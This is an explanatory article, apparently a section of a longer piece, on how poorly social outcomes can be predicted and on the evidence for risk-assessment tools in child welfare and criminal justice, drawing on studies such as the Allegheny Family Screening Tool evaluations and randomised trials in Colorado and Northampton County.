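The low scores in the Challenge could also have been due to its choice of six outcomes. Cantrell and colleagues, who include Salganik, again used data from the Future of Families study, this time from birth to age 9, to predict 484 outcomes at age 15. They combined 2 ways of scaling the data, 10 ways of selecting variables and 17 types of model, with many settings for each type, and tested up to 15,160 models per outcome. They chose the best model for each outcome on one part of the data and scored it on another, which avoids the slight upward bias in the Challenge's winning scores.

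Half of the outcomes had an R² of 0.03 or less. For 31 percent of them, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average for everyone. The study also measured skill, a term from weather forecasting for how much a complex model improves on a simple one:

$$\text{Skill} = R^2_{\text{winning model}} - R^2_{\text{benchmark model}}$$

The benchmark was a regression with a single, automatically chosen predictor. Median skill was 0.01. Among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, the median R² was 0.35 but the median skill was only 0.06.

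The most predictable outcome was whether the child's main caregiver, if a biological parent, was married to the other biological parent, with an R² of 0.63. Household income reached 0.53, and the rest of the top ten were physical traits: height, weight, body mass index and skin colour. The winning model's seemingly unusual skill at predicting height came from a weak benchmark. The model had an R² of 0.62, compared with 0.33 for the benchmark, a simple regression that used only the child's sex. When the researchers added the child's height percentile at age 9 to that regression, its R² also reached 0.62.

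Some types of outcome were modestly easier to predict than others. The median R² was 0.11 for outcomes about parents alone and 0.02 for those about the teenager alone. It was 0.06 for scales that combine several answers and 0.02 for other outcomes, probably because random errors in single answers partly cancel out when answers are combined.

The median also depends on which questions the survey asked. The 484 outcomes include some that few people would need to predict, such as how many school days a week the teenager ate breakfast and whether the home was dark inside. The results so far use only half of the families (2,121), because the researchers are keeping the other half to check their findings. The researchers also left out the newest methods, such as language models and TabPFN, a model trained in advance on many different tables of data. The study therefore covers far more outcomes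 than the Challenge did, but it does not test whether a larger sample or a newer kind of model would improve the predictions.

### Outcomes that were easier to predict

The strongest contrary result on the Challenge's own scale is for wages. Zheng and Cheng (2025), in *Social Rigidity Across and Within Generations*, used about 4,000 predictors to estimate how Americans fared economically in middle and later adulthood. Their models did between 10 and 50 percent better than predicting the average, depending on the outcome. Hourly wages were at the top of that range, with an R² of 0.53. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe total income and employment status in the same study as poorly predictable. Information about people's early careers improved the predictions significantly, which fits Lundberg and colleagues' expectation that outcomes which closely follow their own past values would be exceptions.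 Models can use the earlier wages of a worker in their forties, but no such record exists for predicting a nine-year-old's high-school grades.

Other encouraging results use different measures. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that life2vec beat simple baselines at predicting deaths but was right only about 78 percent of the time. That figure is an accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, so it can't be compared with an R² of 0.23 or an F1 of 0.76. Accuracy depends heavily on how common the outcome is. In the Dutch registers, predicting "no child" for everyone would be 85 percent accurate, while the winning model was 87 percent accurate, with an F1 of 0.59 and an R² of 0.35. F1 ignores the people correctly predicted to have no child, and it changes with the cut-off for predicting a child. For life2vec, 78 percent would be a good result if half of the people scored had died, but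 a poor one if only 5 percent had.

Freiesleben and Zezulka also cite Perdomo and colleagues (2025), who reported high accuracy in predicting which students will drop out of school. A predictor can be highly accurate but have little ability to distinguish between individual students. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) credits Perdomo and colleagues with finding that predictors using only neighbourhood or district information are competitive with more complex ones. A predictor based only on the district gives every student there the same score, so it can show which districts have the most dropouts but not which students within a district are more likely to drop out.

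## Whether weak prediction counts against tools in child welfare and criminal justice

Child welfare agencies receive more reports than they can investigate, and judges cannot jail every defendant who might commit a crime before trial. Officials must prioritize cases with or without a model. Defenders of risk assessment tools, the statistical models that score people or families to inform such decisions, therefore apply a different standard from the Challenge's. They argue that a tool only has to rank cases better than officials do without it, even if it cannot predict how any one life will go.

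### What a weak predictor can do

An invented example shows how far apart the two standards are. Of 1,000 families reported to an agency, 50 will suffer serious harm. A tool flags 100 families, 20 of whom are among the 50. The other 30 are among the 900 families without a flag. Suppose the tool's prediction for each family is the rate of harm in its group, which is 20 percent with a flag and 3.3 percent without. Then:

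$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{20(0.8)^2 + 80(0.2)^2 + 30(0.967)^2 + 870(0.033)^2}{50(0.95)^2 + 950(0.05)^2} \approx 1 - \frac{45.0}{47.5} \approx 0.05$$

A tool can score about the same as the best eviction model in the Fragile Families Challenge and still flag families who face four times the average risk. An agency with enough staff for 100 visits would reach 20 families in danger by visiting flagged families, compared with about 5 if it picked families at random.

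On the other hand, 80 of the 100 flags are false, and the tool misses 30 of the 50 families that suffer harm. Whether that is acceptable depends on what officials do after a flag. Offering help to 80 families who turn out not to need it wastes some money, but taking 80 children from their parents by mistake would do serious harm. It also depends on how well officials would have done without the tool. If caseworkers choosing 100 families themselves would have found 10 of the 50, the tool doubles their success, but if they would have found 25, the tool does worse than they would. R² doesn't measure the consequences of a flag or how well officials do without the tool, which is why the 2020 paper told policymakers to check both in their own setting.

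The AUC, or "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is a common measure of how well a tool ranks cases. It is the chance that a randomly chosen family that suffers harm has a higher score than a randomly chosen family that does not, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The invented tool's AUC is about 0.66. The two real child welfare tools described next rank cases better, with AUCs of 0.72 and 0.76, but still far from perfectly.

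### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

The best-known example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County, in the Pittsburgh area of Pennsylvania, introduced in August 2016. Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology led the team that built it, and Emily Putnam-Hornstein was a member. When someone reports possible neglect, the tool uses the county's records on the family to produce a score from 1 to 20. Staff use the score and the allegation to decide whether to investigate. At the highest scores, the system recommends an investigation by default, but a supervisor can override it. State law requires staff to investigate certain abuse allegations whatever the score.

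The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", but the model predicts whether the child will be removed from home in that time. An earlier version also predicted whether someone would report the family again. In *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), the department explained that it had dropped that target because a high score might point to something other than serious abuse or neglect. Removal is a better sign of danger, but it is also officials' decision, so the model partly predicts how officials behave.

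Two of the tool's builders later studied its effects. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, compared reports from before and after the tool's introduction, between 2010 and 2020. Before the tool, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child. That gap narrowed by 3.3 points. The gap in removals within three months narrowed by 1.7 points, or nearly half. For removals, the researchers could also use the reports that staff must always investigate as a comparison group, and found similar results.

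They also found that false positive and false negative rates fell for both Black and white children. This finding bears most directly on accuracy, but the researchers judged errors by whether a child was later removed, so an investigation that led to an unnecessary removal would count as a success.

Rittenhouse and colleagues note that Allegheny's call screeners did not learn what later happened to the families, whether or not they had recommended an investigation. The screeners therefore had little opportunity to improve, which may be one reason unaided staff would do badly at this task. Staff also did not follow the scores blindly. When a technical fault produced some wrong scores, they were less likely to go along with the tool.

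### Two randomised trials

A randomised trial can largely rule out the effects of other changes in a county, which a before-and-after study cannot fully do. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together*, ran such a trial of a similar tool from Vaithianathan's group in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers reviewed new reports and chose about 30 percent of the families to investigate. The researchers randomly selected the families whose scores the teams could see. They then tracked 4,681 children through statewide hospital records, which do not depend on the agency's own judgement of who was in danger.

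The tool's AUC was 0.76. Even for children with the top score of 20, the screen showed a 48 percent chance of removal within two years, so about half of those children could be expected to stay at home.

Children in the group with scores had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, but this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). In a version from January 2025, Grimon and Mills had reported a fall of 29 percent. An index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers had registered the six measures in advance, but not this way of combining them. In another analysis that they had not registered, the number of children in the worst 1 percent of the index fell by 60 percent. The results suggest a real benefit, but its size is uncertain.

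The way the benefit arose complicates the argument about ranking, because it suggests that a tool may improve decisions even if it ranks children no better than the people using it. Teams with the score investigated more of the children who were at risk of ending up in hospital and fewer of the healthier ones, without investigating more families overall or high-scoring children more often. The score did not take account of the new allegation, which the teams heard in full before they saw the score. Grimon and Mills suggest that a summary of the family's history freed the teams to concentrate on the allegation and on what had changed at home. They also estimated that teams using the tool probably did better than the agency would have done by simply following the scores.

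In a second trial, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) studied 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. With the score, more of the children with the highest predicted risk did go into foster care or receive services, and little changed for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and they found no evidence of wider racial gaps.

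A fall in reports is a less reliable sign of safety than a fall in injuries. Reports could fall partly because a child in foster care no longer lives in the home that prompted the first report. In Colorado, hospital visits for harm fell but the number of new reports did not change significantly, and Grimon and Mills concluded that counts of reports are a noisy measure of children's welfare.

### Bail and reoffending

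The best-known case for prediction in criminal justice is a simulation in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used New York City arrest records to model what would happen if judges released defendants in order of predicted risk, starting with the lowest. They estimated that released defendants would commit fewer crimes without the city jailing more people, or that the city could jail fewer people without more crime. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the researchers had to estimate part of the gain. They also assumed that judges would follow the algorithm's ranking, which may not happen in practice.

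Julia Dressel and Hany Farid questioned whether elaborate tools were needed. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), they found that COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts use to assess the risk of reoffending, was no more accurate than people without legal training recruited online. A model with two variables, age and number of previous convictions, did about as well as COMPAS.

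Their result resembles the Challenge's, in which a model with four predictors did nearly as well as the best complex model. The finding weakens the case for paying for a complicated secret formula, but not the case for using statistics. If two variables can match a commercial product, a court could use a rule that defendants can read and check.

The comparison with people held up less well. In *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (2020), Zhiyuan Lin, Jongbin Jung, Sharad Goel and Jennifer Skeem repeated and extended Dressel and Farid's experiment. Dressel and Farid had told participants after each case whether they were right and given them only a few facts about each defendant. Lin and colleagues found that algorithms had a clearer advantage when people received no feedback or had more information to weigh. Those conditions are closer to the work of judges and Allegheny's call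 screeners.

A more accurate forecast helps only if it improves decisions. Eiermann (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, cited research that found only limited efficiency gains from criminal justice tools. One study reported that the expected gains "did not occur". Another, which covered only one judge, reported that a tool had "little overall impact" on decisions.

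### What happened when agencies adopted the tools

Eiermann's own study is the broadest test in child welfare. It covers 1,028,074 reports from 121 counties in eight states that adopted tools between 2016 and 2019. These counties used scores during investigations, after staff had decided to look into a report. Nearly all used Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback, which predicts whether investigators will confirm maltreatment again within 12 months. A score above 50 percent usually prompts the caseworker and a supervisor to review the case more closely.

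Eiermann matched cases from the year after a county adopted a tool with similar cases in the same county from the year before. The share of investigations that confirmed maltreatment fell by 0.8 percentage points, from roughly one in five. It fell among Black and Hispanic children but did not clearly change among white children. Among the tenth of children at highest risk, it rose by 2.1 points. Eiermann had no access to the tools' real scores and used a substitute model to identify this group. Families in the group were more likely than average to receive public assistance.

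The tools were meant to prevent repeated maltreatment, but new confirmations within 12 months rose by 1.3 points. Eiermann advised caution about attributing the rise to the tools, because of the results of a placebo test with a false adoption date, but no version of the analysis showed a fall. This is evidence against the tools' usefulness. Eiermann did not examine their accuracy, and even an accurate warning does little good if the agency has no effective help to offer.

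Staff may also pay little attention to the scores. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports, some with a score. They found only two instances of caseworkers changing a decision because of a high score. Teams paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When teams disagreed with a score, they often said that the tool gave too much weight to a family's history and did not account for the family's present circumstances, but they did not object to the tool on principle.

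Such results have not ended the use of the tools. Eiermann and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that child welfare agencies in many US counties, including most major metropolitan areas, use them. Some states have pulled back over concerns about racial bias. Oregon stopped using its screening tool in 2022, and California abandoned plans for one.

### Objections that better accuracy would not answer

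*Against Predictive Optimization* (2024), by Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, challenges the idea that accuracy can justify such tools. Narayanan also co-wrote the Challenge paper. The four object to making decisions about individuals based on predictions of what will happen to them. They include the limited predictability of social outcomes among the practice's flaws, but several of their other objections would still apply to a much more accurate model.

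One objection is that a good prediction need not lead to a good decision. An agency can know that a family is at high risk without knowing whether an investigation would help. Grimon and Mills use the same distinction to explain their results. They say the score measured the level of risk, while the social workers also considered how much difference a visit would make. The objection is therefore strongest where a score alone determines the decision. It is weaker where staff make the decision, as they did in Colorado. Allegheny's default recommendation for the highest scores falls between the two.

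Another objection is that the recorded outcome is often a poor substitute for the one that matters, as when a child's removal from the home is used to measure harm to the child. The Colorado data partly counter this objection. Among children whose teams saw no score, those with higher scores went on to have more hospital visits linked to maltreatment, so the tool was predicting more than the agency's own behaviour.

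Wang and colleagues also argue that people need a way to contest decisions about them. An Associated Press investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center reported that families in Allegheny and their lawyers are not allowed to know the scores. Improving the model would not help these families contest decisions. The county has disputed other parts of the AP's coverage, mainly about race.

### How far the Challenge's results transfer

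The studies in favour of the tools address general concerns about whether the tools work and are fair. They were not written in reply to Salganik, and they do not show that his results are wrong. Cantrell and colleagues, including Salganik, have since compared the Future of Families data with the conditions in which agencies use predictive models. The table lists their main points, with details from the Colorado tool.

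| | Future of Families data | Tools in use | Easier to predict with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | About 2,100 families for training in the Challenge | Often far more; about 500,000 records of reported children in Colorado | Tools in use |
| Information on each person | Thousands of survey variables since birth | Usually less; several hundred variables from records in Colorado | Survey data |
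| Time ahead | Six years | Often weeks or months; two years in Colorado | Tools in use |
| Model design | One standard procedure in the 484-outcome study | Can be tailored to a single outcome | Tools in use |
| Period | Same generation for training and testing | Later cases than those used for training | Survey data |

The last row refers to what the researchers call temporal drift, when patterns from earlier years no longer hold. This is a concern in Colorado, where the developers trained the model on reports from 2010 to 2014 and the trial began in 2020.

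The survey has many low-income families and people of colour, who are also over-represented in child welfare and criminal justice, so the people in the two settings are fairly similar. The outcomes being predicted are probably less alike. Most of the Colorado tool's predictive power comes from a household's past contact with child protection, and removing a child from home is a further step in the same system. Outcomes that depend closely on earlier events of the same kind tend to be easier to predict, so removal may well be more predictable than a teenager's grades.

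Some of these differences could make tools in use more accurate than the survey models, and others could make them less accurate. Cantrell and colleagues do not claim to know which effect is larger. The Dutch competition on births gives reason to doubt that more cases will make up for less detailed information. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that a mistake in either direction matters, because governments may pass up useful tools or spend money on ones that harm the people they are meant to help.

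The Challenge's finding about simple models may apply to these tools more readily than its accuracy scores do. The Colorado tool's builders considered more complex methods but chose a form of logistic regression because it ran faster. Past contact with child protection supplies most of the tool's predictive power, so a count of earlier reports and investigations would be an obvious benchmark. If that count ranked families nearly as well as the tool, an agency could give its staff much the same information without a model of several hundred variables.
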